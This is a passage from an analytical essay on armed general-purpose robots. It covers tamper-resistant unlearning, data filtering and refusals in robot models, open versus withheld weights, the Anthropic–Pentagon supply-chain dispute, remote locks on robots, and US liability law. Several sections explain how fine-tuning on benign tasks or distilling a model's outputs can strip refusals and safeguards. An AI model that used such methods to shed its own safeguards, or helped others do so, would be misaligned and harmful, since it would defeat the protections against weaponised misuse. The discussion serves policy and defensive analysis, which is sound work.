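The biology in these experiments is fairly separate from other subjects, so a model can lose its knowledge of how viruses spread through the air and still write letters, summarise contracts and explain photosynthesis. An armed robot, however, mostly needs abilities that peaceful robots need too.

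| Ability | Who else needs it | Would removing it hinder an integrator? |
|---|---|---|
| Following a person | Film crews, luggage carriers | Hardly; other software can do it |
| Keeping a camera on a moving object | Inspectors, sports broadcasters | Hardly, for the same reason |
| Squeezing a handle or trigger | Anyone whose robot uses a drill or spray bottle | Perhaps, on a robot with hands; not if the gun has a remote trigger |
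| Recognising a rifle | Bomb squads, security firms | Hardly; pictures of rifles are plentiful |
| Handling a firearm | Armed forces and few others | Perhaps, on a robot with hands |

TAR's formula shows why the skill of following a person is so difficult to remove. If a developer declares it the forbidden skill, T penalises the model for following people well after fine-tuning, and R penalises it for following them badly beforehand. Both penalties can be low at once only if training the model to follow people makes it worse at following them. A company that wants its robot to carry travellers' luggage would do this training, and the safeguard would resist it just as it would resist an attacker's.

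This conflict is much less serious for chatbots, which most people use without fine-tuning. Physical Intelligence, by contrast, expects people to use its repository mainly for fine-tuning. A robot model that resisted all fine-tuning would be useless to most people who downloaded it, so the safeguard has to resist only the forbidden kinds of training, which may look almost the same as the permitted kinds.

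Filtering training data has a similar problem. O'Brien and colleagues could begin with a list of words like "pathogen". A recording of a robot arm tracking a football contains no such clue, yet an arm trained on it would learn much of what it needs to track a person. The developer could delete every recording of a robot pointing something at something else, but then its robots wouldn't learn to weld, paint or operate a camera.

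Firearm handling is the most promising skill to leave out of a robot's training demonstrations, because so few honest customers need it. However, O'Brien and colleagues rely on the high cost of good training material as an obstacle, and that cost is much lower here. Expert biology takes years to learn, whereas π0 needed at most 20 hours of recordings for a range of new tasks. If an operator earned $50 an hour, 20 hours would cost $1,000 in wages, compared with more than $200,000 for the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity material. Teaching a robot to handle a firearm might well take longer than teaching it to fold a shirt, but probably not 200 times as long.

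Making a model unable to recognise weapons might be harmful. A robot that cannot tell a rifle from a broom cannot refuse to pick up the rifle, and its maker cannot use the model to detect a gun mounted on the robot's back. O'Brien and colleagues discuss similar results for language models, where filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in only a small share of the training data, but not for general tendencies such as complying with harmful requests. Whether a robot will point a tool at somebody is more like a tendency than precise knowledge, since the robot already has to know how to point tools.

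Refusals are the remaining safeguard, but they may have a further weakness in robot models. Language models can lose their safeguards when people fine-tune them for innocent reasons. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, one existing defence quickly stopped working after the model was trained on ordinary encyclopaedia text, although the filtered models were unaffected. If robot models behave the same way, a warehouse operator could erase a refusal by training a robot to pack boxes, without anyone intending or noticing it.

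Tamirisa, O'Brien, Qi and Hossain and their colleagues all tested language models, not vision-language-action models, so it is uncertain how far their numbers apply to robots. O'Brien and colleagues list models that process more than text as a subject for future work. A robot's movements might be more entangled with one another than facts about biology are, which would make selective removal even harder.

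A direct test would not be difficult to design. Researchers could train a robot model to refuse to point a harmless object at a mannequin, then measure how many hours of recordings it takes to undo the refusal. They would also need to measure how many hours it takes an honest customer to teach the protected model an ordinary task. The safeguard would be useful if undoing the refusal took 200 hours and the ordinary task still took 20, but not if both took 200, because it would then drive away customers as well as attackers.

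### What withholding the weights achieves

If nobody can reliably protect open weights, developers can withhold them, but this would do very little to prevent people from arming quadrupeds. A purchased quadruped comes with a working walking controller, and training another takes little computing time. In 2021, Nikita Rudin and colleagues at ETH Zurich and NVIDIA used one graphics processor to train a simulated quadruped to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on rough ground in about twenty. They then ran the controller on a real robot. The ability to follow a person is also common, and DJI's camera drones have had it since 2016.

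Withholding weights matters more when a robot must follow a spoken instruction and handle objects in an unfamiliar room, because nobody can train a model to do that in twenty minutes. A private integrator who wanted this ability would have to rent a hosted model, where the developer can at least watch for misuse, or use whatever models others have published.

An American company that kept its weights private might prevent foreign integrators from getting the best model, but not from getting a capable one, because other developers have published many of theirs. *美超六成AI词元用在中国开源AI模型 美国寻求自研替代方案* (2026) reports an estimate by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, that more than 60 percent of the AI tokens consumed in the United States go through open models from Chinese companies. Michael wants American open models as an alternative. The two countries' models are also hard to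 separate. NVIDIA says that the part of GR00T N1.7 that interprets images and instructions uses the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL.

People can also train a smaller model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation that doesn't require the stronger model's weights. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents found that military-linked researchers had used outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models in this way. One PLA unit could not send classified material to an outside service, so it had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code and used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks. North University of China, one of Unitree's customers, used an Anthropic model to generate training data for monitoring social media.

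Anthropic told Reuters that a distilled model may lose the safeguards of the original. Distillation therefore raises the same problem as open weights, though the copy is usually weaker and the original's developer may notice the requests used to create the copy.

Distilling a robot model would probably be slower than distilling a chatbot. A customer can request thousands of text answers from a chatbot in an hour, but querying a robot model requires realistic camera images, which take a robot or a good simulation of one to produce. This might give the developer of a hosted robot model more time to notice unusual activity. But someone who has a robot and an operator can record demonstrations and doesn't need to copy anybody's model.

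### The case for open release

NVIDIA argues that progress in robotics suffers because data, models and testing tools are expensive and scattered, and that sharing them would help as it has elsewhere in AI. This is plausible, because most universities could not collect 10,000 hours of robot data, but they can start from π0, which has already been trained on that much. Open weights also let outsiders look for faults without asking the developer's permission. O'Brien and colleagues needed full access to the weights to study filtering as closely as they did, and they published their own models so that others could check the work.

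Privacy is another advantage, since a home robot that runs an open model doesn't have to send its camera images to anyone. An owner who downloads the model can also keep using it if the developer goes bankrupt or closes the owner's account by mistake.

After the ChatBIT report, Meta defended openness on different grounds, saying that one outdated American model was irrelevant when China was already investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. Meta may have been right about ChatBIT, but if the model made no difference to the PLA, Meta's ban on military use was not protecting anyone from the PLA either. The argument also applies only to models that are already behind the best available, so it does not justify releasing a better one.

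The most serious objection to open release is that it is permanent. A company that starts with a hosted model can spend a year observing how people misuse it before deciding whether to publish the weights, but a company that publishes them first cannot withdraw them. Google DeepMind gives its vision-language-action model only to early-access partners, which keeps that choice open. This also shuts out researchers who have no connection to the company, so it would be hard to justify permanently for models that pose little danger.

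How much danger a release adds depends on what people can already download. Another open model that can follow a person or pack a box gives an integrator almost nothing new. The first open model that let a humanoid reliably use any tool it found, on a spoken order, would add more danger, and its developer should test before release how easily someone could fine-tune it for violence. OpenAI did something similar with its gpt-oss language models, fine-tuning them as an attacker might and reporting the results before releasing the weights. As of August 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identified no other leading open-weight model whose developer had done the same.

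## When the armed forces are the integrator

Unlike a hobbyist, an army that puts a gun on a robot may be acting lawfully, on the orders of an elected government and for a good reason, such as sending a machine through a doorway ahead of a soldier. It also has powers that no private integrator has, so most safeguards work differently against it.

A manufacturer can easily screen an army, but refusing to sell to it may achieve little. When the US Army obtained its 2023 waiver to buy two Unitree Go2s, the procurement records described them as crucial tools, according to Martina. The rules gave Unitree no say in the waiver. If the Army ordered directly from Unitree, the company could refuse the sale, worth about $3,200, but the Army could then buy from a reseller.

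Armed forces can demand different terms before they sign a contract. If the US government breaks the terms, the maker can generally sue it for money but cannot get a court to order it to comply. The maker's locks and monitoring are weaker too, because armed forces can run robots and AI models on closed networks.

### How AI companies' military policies changed

In January 2024, OpenAI removed a blanket ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policies. It kept the rule against developing or using weapons, which it enforced a year later against the hobbyist with the motorised rifle. By the end of 2024, it was working with the arms company Anduril on defences against drones, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

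Meta gave US defence agencies and their contractors permission to use Llama in November 2024, soon after the ChatBIT report, and in 2025 it extended the permission to more allied governments and NATO. Anyone could already download the models, so the permission only removed Meta's legal objection to their use.

Google's reversal went furthest. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, the company promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It deleted that list of forbidden uses in February 2025. In its principles, Google now promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, which would allow much weapons work. Since December 2025, the Pentagon has offered Google's Gemini models to its staff through its internal platform, GenAI.mil.

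So all three companies now allow American military use, and most of the remaining limits are in contracts. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. The public may now learn very little from a company's usage policy about what its military customers can do.

### Anthropic's two conditions

Anthropic, which develops Claude, was already supplying the US military when the two fell out over such a clause. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for them were looser than its commercial terms and even allowed offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could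 not enforce these limits technically or see directly how the military used Claude.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He was also concerned that AI had made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law did not address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

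Relations worsened after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes media reports that the operation was the 3 January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. But Emil Michael, the official negotiating with him, wrote that the incident had raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software.

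On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats seem hard to justify together, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

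Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded that it had no legal basis for Hegseth's order. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. OpenAI said the deal allowed all lawful uses but left the company in control of its own safety software. Amodei called this arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo.

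Even then, the negotiations continued. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice that it was a security risk, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that they were "very close".

### Two courts and two definitions of risk

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic brought two cases. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim in the California case. The law at issue there covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. Lin held that Congress had covert acts in mind, not an open refusal to accept a contract term. She also found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising them and had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

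By then, the government had retreated from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into Claude. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was still free to choose another supplier.

The second case went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In April, the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that the judges weighed one company's financial losses against the danger of interfering with military purchasing during an armed conflict.

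On 25 September, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one under a 2018 law with a broader definition of risk. As Bot Mutiny explains, the majority read that law to cover the possibility that "any person", not just an adversary, might "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

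Anthropic had pointed out that it had no remote kill switch. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the military cannot keep using old versions forever. At the hearing in May, Katsas had already suggested setting the kill switch aside, since the Pentagon would still worry that the model was unpredictable. The government's lawyer talked more about trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

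The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. In the passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation* (2026), Katsas noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon had kept trying to expand its work with the company until Anthropic refused the contract term. Lin had reached the opposite conclusion about the parallel designation, partly because of Hegseth's public attacks on the company's "arrogance".

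Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" meant something deceptive because Congress had listed it alongside words like "sabotage". She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained what threats it was worried about.

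On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Earlier in the case, retired senior officers, several trade associations and some employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google had supported the company.

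Anthropic's request for the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its Pentagon case was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. A victory might come too late for Anthropic to recover much of the business. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, reports that the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic by September.

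### What the ruling means for locks in robots

The majority's reasoning could be worse for a robot maker than it was for Anthropic. Anthropic could influence Claude only by training the next version, but Boston Dynamics can let a Spot's licence expire, and its terms of sale allow it to disable a robot used as a weapon.

Suppose the US Army bought fifty Spots with one-year licences for bomb disposal, then mounted rifles on five of them. If Boston Dynamics found out and refused to renew those five licences, the robots would stop working when the licences expired. The company would have denied the Army the use of its equipment, and on the majority's reading the company's good motive would not matter. The Pentagon might not have to wait for such a refusal, because the 2018 law concerns risk and the company's published terms include its power to disable robots. The law probably covers robots,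 since it extends to devices with embedded information technology.

Nobody has tried this against a robot maker. The Pentagon would also have to decide that the risk was serious enough to justify excluding the company, and that case would be harder to make for fifty bomb disposal robots than for an AI model used across the department.

Lin's interpretation would protect Boston Dynamics better, because a lock that the company discloses before the sale would be hard to call covert. But she also noted in her ruling that Anthropic had no access to its models once the military had installed them, whereas a maker with a remote shutdown switch would still have some access to its robots.

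Constantin reports that a June 2026 presidential memo bars vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on unless the government approves first. If the same rule applied to robots, Boston Dynamics would need the Pentagon's approval to switch off a Spot that the Pentagon had armed, and might also need it to fix a security flaw.

Armed forces would have a legitimate reason to reject remote locks even if they fully trusted the maker's judgment, because a soldier sheltering behind a robot could die if the company's licence server went down or someone broke into it.

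A maker could therefore sell armed forces a version without remote shutdown or expiring licences, and rely on a contract to prohibit weapons. This would meet the military's need for reliability but remove the locks for the kind of customer behind most of the documented cases. The maker might still be excluded, as Anthropic was over limits that were only contractual.

Another option is for the maker to build in a fixed limit and disclose it in advance. For example, the robot could be designed never to accept an unapproved device through its ports. The maker would then not have to decide anything in the middle of a battle. The majority might still object that the maker could change the limit in the next model, but the Army would at least know what it was buying. The limit would still not stop a gun with its own trigger, which can fire without using the ports.

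### Who should decide what an army may do with a robot?

The first argument for leaving lawful military use to elected governments is accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can stop funding a weapon, but the public doesn't elect the people who run Boston Dynamics or Anthropic. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. His language was heated, but a democracy has good reason not to let private companies control its armed forces.

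Suppliers' restrictions also create a practical problem, because an armed robot contains products from many companies. If the maker allowed only scouting, the model developer forbade tracking people and the camera supplier forbade use abroad, a commander might need legal advice before every patrol. Michael complained that Anthropic expected the Pentagon to call it in real time for permission to depart from one of its limits. Anthropic was apparently offering to make exceptions, but an army could hardly run an operation if it had to call a supplier for permission.

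However, a government can decide what its army does without being entitled to every company's help, as Ghost Robotics accepts by choosing its customers. The Pentagon could have bought from someone else, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from. "Lawful" is also a weak standard where few laws apply. The main American rules on autonomous weapons are in a Pentagon directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite. Accountability to voters does not protect foreigners. Haitians, for example, cannot vote out the government of the Salvadoran soldiers who took armed robot dogs to Haiti.

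A company can refuse because it knows more than the government about how its product fails, without claiming better moral judgment. Recoil can knock over a Go1, for example, so Unitree would have a sound reason not to supply it as a gun platform, whatever the company thought of the war. Amodei made this kind of argument about autonomous warfare. A company can also refuse on grounds of conscience. Many countries excuse individuals from bearing arms, even in wartime, and a company's owners and managers have a similar, though weaker, claim not to make weapons.

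The technical argument weakens as the product becomes more reliable, which an army can test for itself. It also gives less support to Anthropic's limit on surveillance, which rested largely on gaps in the law that better technology would not close. Conscience is a better basis for that limit, but it justifies declining to take part more than it justifies controlling what the customer does later. Refusal is also more serious when no other company can supply what the army needs, because it then comes close to the veto that Hegseth described.

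A company's refusal is much easier to defend if it states its limits before the sale, while the government can still buy elsewhere. If it disables a robot during an operation, the government has no time to find a replacement, and soldiers may die. However, if a maker knew that soldiers were using its robots to commit an atrocity, such as shooting prisoners, it should stop helping them whatever the contract said, although it would rarely have reliable evidence while this was happening.

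Constantin points out that in Europe, a company that refused a military use would have only its contract to rely on, because the European Union's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.

### Unitree and the Chinese state

The argument from democratic accountability doesn't apply to China, whose government doesn't face competitive elections. Anthropic could refuse publicly and go to court, but Unitree has no apparent way to do either.

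The state has also given Unitree a great deal of support. According to a government document that Kharon reviewed, emergency public funding "brought it back to life" when it was close to collapse in 2017. The city of Hangzhou subsidises it heavily, and the investment arm of state-owned China Mobile helped fund it in 2025. In February 2025, President Xi Jinping invited six entrepreneurs, including Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, to speak at a closed-door meeting.

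State funding alone does not show that the Chinese army directs Unitree. Martina reports that Unitree based its most successful robot dogs partly on openly published research that the US Army had funded, and this funding gave the US Army no control over the company. But Unitree needs the goodwill of Chinese officials, and a public quarrel with the Chinese army could harm it much more than losing one contract would.

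The United States and China both have laws that can force companies to help. The American government can use the Defense Production Act, and a 2010 Chinese law allows the state to requisition civilian equipment during a national defence mobilisation. The countries differ in what a company can do in response. Anthropic published its refusal, sued the government twice and won once. China's 2025 publication rules may prevent Unitree from even describing how the army uses its robots.

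Unitree says that it does not sell to the Chinese military. If so, it may never have had to refuse an order. But outsiders cannot tell whether the company privately objects to the army's use of its robots or is happy with it. YingYu Lin, an expert on the Chinese army at Taiwan's Tamkang University, told Kharon that the propaganda film featuring a Go2 showed a "mutual understanding" between the two sides. That is possible, but the army made the film, and Unitree may have had no say in it.

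It would be harsh to blame Unitree for not defying its own government when that might destroy the company. But Unitree has this excuse only for the Chinese state's use of its robots. It could screen buyers and supervise resellers abroad without confronting the Chinese army.

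## Who is liable when an armed robot injures someone

A person injured by an armed robot needs someone to pay the medical bills, whether or not the robot's maker is morally to blame. No court appears to have ruled on an injury caused by an armed general-purpose robot, which is unsurprising because none of the documented cases involves such an injury. Lawyers would have to argue from rules that courts developed for machine tools, handguns and social networks, so most answers about liability for robots are inferences.

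A hypothetical case makes the rules easier to compare. A maker sells a quadruped robot to a reseller, who sells it to a two-person company (the integrator). The integrator mounts a rifle with its own remote trigger on the robot and sells the armed robot to a warehouse owner. One night the owner sees a figure on his screen, takes it for a burglar and fires. The bullet hits a cyclist on the road outside. The cyclist's medical bills and lost earnings total $1 million.

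The warehouse owner is the easiest person to hold liable, because firing towards a public road is clearly careless and probably criminal. But he may not have $1 million, and liability insurance commonly excludes deliberate shootings, so the cyclist's lawyer will look for a company that can pay.

In the United States, how much a solvent defendant pays depends on the state. Suppose a jury awards $1 million to a cyclist injured by an armed robot and assigns 60 percent of the fault to the warehouse owner, 30 percent to the integrator and 10 percent to the robot's maker. Only the maker is solvent. In a state where each party pays only its own share, the cyclist gets $100,000. In a state with joint and several liability, she can collect the full $1 million from the maker, which may then try to recover $900,000 from the two insolvent parties. Either way, she first has to show that the maker was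 at fault or that its robot was defective.

### American claims about the robot's design

American product liability is mostly state law. A Massachusetts bill includes a private right to sue, but without such a law, a person injured by an armed robot would have to rely on general liability rules.

Many courts follow a 1998 summary of product liability law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors. It says a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and omitting that alternative made the product not reasonably safe. The cyclist therefore has to describe a safer design for the robot. This is hard when the rifle has its own trigger, because only a weapon detector might have detected the rifle, and no maker has published a working one.

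Her claim would be stronger if the integrator had connected the rifle to the robot's ports, since the maker could have designed the robot to reject devices it had not approved. A jury would have to weigh that protection against the inconvenience it would cause universities and inspection firms. California law can be more favourable to her, because once she shows that the design contributed to her injury, the maker may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

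Makers must also allow for foreseeable misuse, as a chair maker must expect people to stand on chairs. Arming robots is foreseeable, as the signatories of the 2022 pledge acknowledged. But in some states, a maker isn't liable for a modification just because it was foreseeable. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine so that it could make strings of beads, and a worker's hand went through the hole. New York's highest court held that the maker was not liable for such a substantial modification, however foreseeable.

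Mounting a rifle on a robot seems at least as substantial a modification as cutting a hole in a gate. The cyclist could reply that the factory had bypassed a safety feature, whereas the robot had none to bypass. Other states give more weight to whether the maker could have foreseen the modification, so her case might succeed there even if it would fail in New York.

The cyclist might also argue that the maker should have warned buyers. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a supermarket had removed the guard from a meat grinder, and a 17-year-old employee lost his hand. New York's highest court held that a maker may have to warn about a foreseeable modification even when it isn't liable for the design. A warning helps when the person at risk doesn't know a guard is missing. But the integrator already knew that rifles are dangerous, and the cyclist would not have seen a warning on the robot.

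The maker could also argue that it only supplied a component. Under the component-parts rule, the supplier of a sound component is generally not liable when someone else builds it into a dangerous product. It can be liable if it substantially participated in the integration and the integration made the finished product defective. A maker that sold an ordinary quadruped through a reseller did not participate. Ghost Robotics would have a harder time using this defence if the SWORD rifle system turned out to be defective, because it was a partner in the project.

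Suppose instead that the warehouse owner never fires, but the robot slips on a wet ramp and the jolt sets off the rifle. The integrator is then much more likely to be liable, because a court could easily find that a gun that fires when its carrier falls is defective. When the owner aims and fires, the armed robot may have worked exactly as designed, so a product liability claim would be hard to make even against the integrator. The robot's maker might also be liable for the accident if a faulty leg motor caused the fall, but it would argue that the same fall would have done no more than break an inspection camera if the robot had been carrying one.

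### Carelessness in making the sale

The cyclist can also sue for negligence, which means arguing that the maker or reseller failed to take reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand gave a well-known version of the test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

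**B < P × L**

Juries don't normally make this calculation, but it shows why some precautions are easier to demand than others. Screening 18,000 buyers a year at the $100 each assumed earlier would cost $1.8 million. If every injury cost $1 million, screening would have to prevent almost two a year to pass the test. Recording each robot's serial number and buyer might cost $2 a robot, or $36,000 a year. That would pass if it prevented one such injury in 27 years. A court that placed a higher value on a life or a lost limb would demand more precautions.

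Even a careless maker may owe no legal duty to a stranger injured by someone else's crime. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court rejected a claim that gun makers had marketed handguns negligently. The court thought the makers had too little control over the criminals, and it noted that the plaintiffs had not shown which groups of dealers disproportionately supplied the illegal market. A robot maker could argue that it has even less reason than a gun maker to expect a shooting. But a person shot by an armed robot might know exactly which reseller sold it, and so have evidence that the *Hamilton* plaintiffs lacked.

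She would then have to prove causation. The closest recent case began in December 2025, when Ukrainian plaintiffs sued Intel, AMD, Texas Instruments and the distributor Mouser over chips in Russian and Iranian weapons, including the Shahed 136 drone and the Iskander-M missile. Euronews (2025) reported that the plaintiffs accused the companies of weak compliance and poor supervision of their supply chains, not of supplying Russia directly. According to The Texas Lawbook, the complaint alleged that government agencies, forensic investigators and the press had given the companies extensive notice. Unitree is in a similar position after years of reports about its armed robots.

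On 1 July 2026, Judge Sidney Fitzwater dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had failed to plead causation (Curriden, 2026). He also held that federal law did not preempt, or displace, the state law they relied on. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that a supplier can never be liable for a diverted product.

The cyclist can prove causation more easily in one respect, because police can pick up the robot and read its serial number, whereas a chip may pass through many hands before it reaches a missile. But she must also show that reasonable care would have prevented the shooting. If the integrator would have told the reseller that it wanted a robot for inspecting roofs, screening might have made no difference.

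She would have a stronger case against the reseller if the integrator had emailed it to ask whether the robot could withstand a rifle's recoil. That might support a claim for negligent entrustment, which applies when someone supplies a dangerous thing to a person they know, or should know, is likely to use it in an unreasonably risky way. The reseller could still answer that some people legally shoot at targets on private land and that the email did not mention chasing burglars. The reseller's knowledge also doesn't automatically count against the maker.

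A foreign maker may also dispute the court's power to hear the case. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that New Jersey courts could not hear a worker's claim against a British company that had sold its metal-shearing machines through an American distributor. A maker that regularly sold robots to customers in the cyclist's state would have a weaker objection. Even if the cyclist won, she might have trouble collecting from a company whose assets were in China.

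### When selling a product becomes aiding a crime

Aiding and abetting is a more serious accusation than negligence. It makes someone liable for a wrong they knowingly helped another person commit. The leading modern case is the US Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), which arose from a 2017 terrorist attack in which a gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub on behalf of the Islamic State group (ISIS). The family of one victim sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under an American antiterrorism law, arguing that the companies knew ISIS used their services for recruitment and fundraising but did too little to remove it.

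The plaintiffs had to show that ISIS committed a wrong, that the companies were generally aware of their role in its activities, and that they gave knowing and substantial assistance. The Court accepted the first two points but unanimously rejected the third, because the companies had built services for the public and then, at most, "stood back and watched". ISIS used the same services as everybody else, and the recommendation software matched its videos with interested users as it did other content. The plaintiffs did not allege that ISIS had planned the attack on these platforms, or even that the gunman had used them.

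Greater knowledge of the wrongdoing can partly make up for more limited assistance, and vice versa. A company that gives direct and extraordinary help may therefore be liable on weaker evidence of its intentions than one that provides an ordinary service. The Court also left open the possibility that a seller could be liable for supplying "such dangerous wares" to a terrorist group, giving morphine as an example. An unarmed four-legged robot is probably closer to a mobile phone, the Court's example of a product that criminals can exploit without making its supplier culpable.

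The US Supreme Court's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) is even closer to the case of armed robots, because it concerned physical products that reached criminals through independent dealers. Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers, alleging that they supplied dealers they knew were selling illegally to traffickers, failed to supervise their distribution networks, and designed and marketed guns to appeal to drug cartels.

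The accusation that manufacturers knowingly supplied rogue dealers failed partly because they sold to wholesale distributors, who then sold to the dealers. Mexico had not named the dealers or shown that manufacturers usually learned who they were. Failing to supervise the dealers was inaction, which rarely counts as aiding and abetting. The complaint about the rifles' designs also failed because many law-abiding people bought the same rifles. Mexico also complained that the manufacturers had not made serial numbers harder to remove, but federal law did not require this, and the Court held that the omission did not make them participants in the crimes.

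The Court contrasted both decisions with *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), about a mail-order pharmacy that sold morphine to a small-town doctor. Most doctors needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. This one bought 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. The pharmacy knew his purchases were suspicious but encouraged them with discounts and high-pressure sales methods, and it continued after the authorities had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a supplier.

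The maker of the robot that injured the cyclist is much more like the gun manufacturers than the pharmacy. It sold to a reseller on ordinary terms and had never heard of the warehouse owner. Omitting a lock that no law required would probably not make it an accomplice. The result might change if the integrator had told the maker that it was arming robots to shoot trespassers, and the maker had then offered a bulk discount and sent an engineer to help steady the rifle.

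These decisions limit claims for aiding and abetting, but they don't protect a company from every other claim. Mexico had mainly accused the gun manufacturers of negligence, but a federal statute blocked the ordinary negligence claim, so Mexico had to prove something closer to complicity.

### Does the gun industry's legal shield cover robots?

The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 bars most lawsuits against gun manufacturers and sellers over other people's criminal or unlawful misuse of their products. The protection applies only to firearms, ammunition and their component parts. Manufacturers must hold a federal firearms licence to qualify, and the Act also protects licensed importers and dealers, as well as ammunition sellers. 18 USC 921 defines a firearm as essentially a weapon that uses an explosive to expel a projectile.

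No court has apparently applied these definitions to an armed robot, so the following answers are inferences from the text.

| Party | Protected against a suit over criminal misuse? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the robot | Almost certainly not | The robot isn't a firearm, and the maker normally has no firearms licence |
| Maker of the rifle | Yes, if licensed | This is the situation the statute was written for |
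| Company that arms and sells robots | Perhaps, if licensed | The armed robot might count as a firearm |
| Hobbyist who arms one robot | Probably not | A hobbyist is not a licensed manufacturer or dealer |
| Seller of a robot with a flamethrower | Probably not | A flamethrower doesn't use an explosive to expel a projectile |

If somebody mounts a rifle on a robot, the robot's maker might try to argue that the robot is a component part of a firearm. The maker would still have to meet the licensing requirement, and the argument would conflict with any public statements it has made that its robots are not weapons.

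The shield has exceptions, including one for negligent entrustment and one for sellers who knowingly break a law on selling or marketing guns. In 2019, Connecticut's highest court used the marketing exception to let families of the Sandy Hook school shooting victims sue Remington over its advertising. The company's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022. An integrator that advertised its armed robot as a way to shoot burglars could face a similar claim if the advertisement broke a state law.

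The statute also allows claims for defects, unless someone fired the weapon through a deliberate criminal act. The crime then counts as the only legal cause of the injury, even if the design was also bad. The cyclist may therefore be able to bring a defect claim against the integrator if the rifle went off when the robot slipped, but not if the warehouse owner committed a crime by firing it.

If the warehouse owner has no money and the statute protects the gun maker and the integrator, the robot maker may be the only solvent company the cyclist can sue for ordinary negligence. No comparable statute protects the robot maker, even though its product is far less dangerous than a rifle.

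### When a contractor can use the government's defence

If a soldier fires the robot's weapon, American law generally requires the injured person to sue the government rather than the soldier. But the government has not agreed to pay claims that arise from wartime combat or arise abroad, so a foreign bystander may have to hope for a voluntary payment or sue the contractor.

The contractor may then rely on the defence set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), in which a Marine drowned after his helicopter crashed into the sea. His family blamed an escape hatch that opened outwards. The Supreme Court held that a supplier of military equipment is not liable under state law for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

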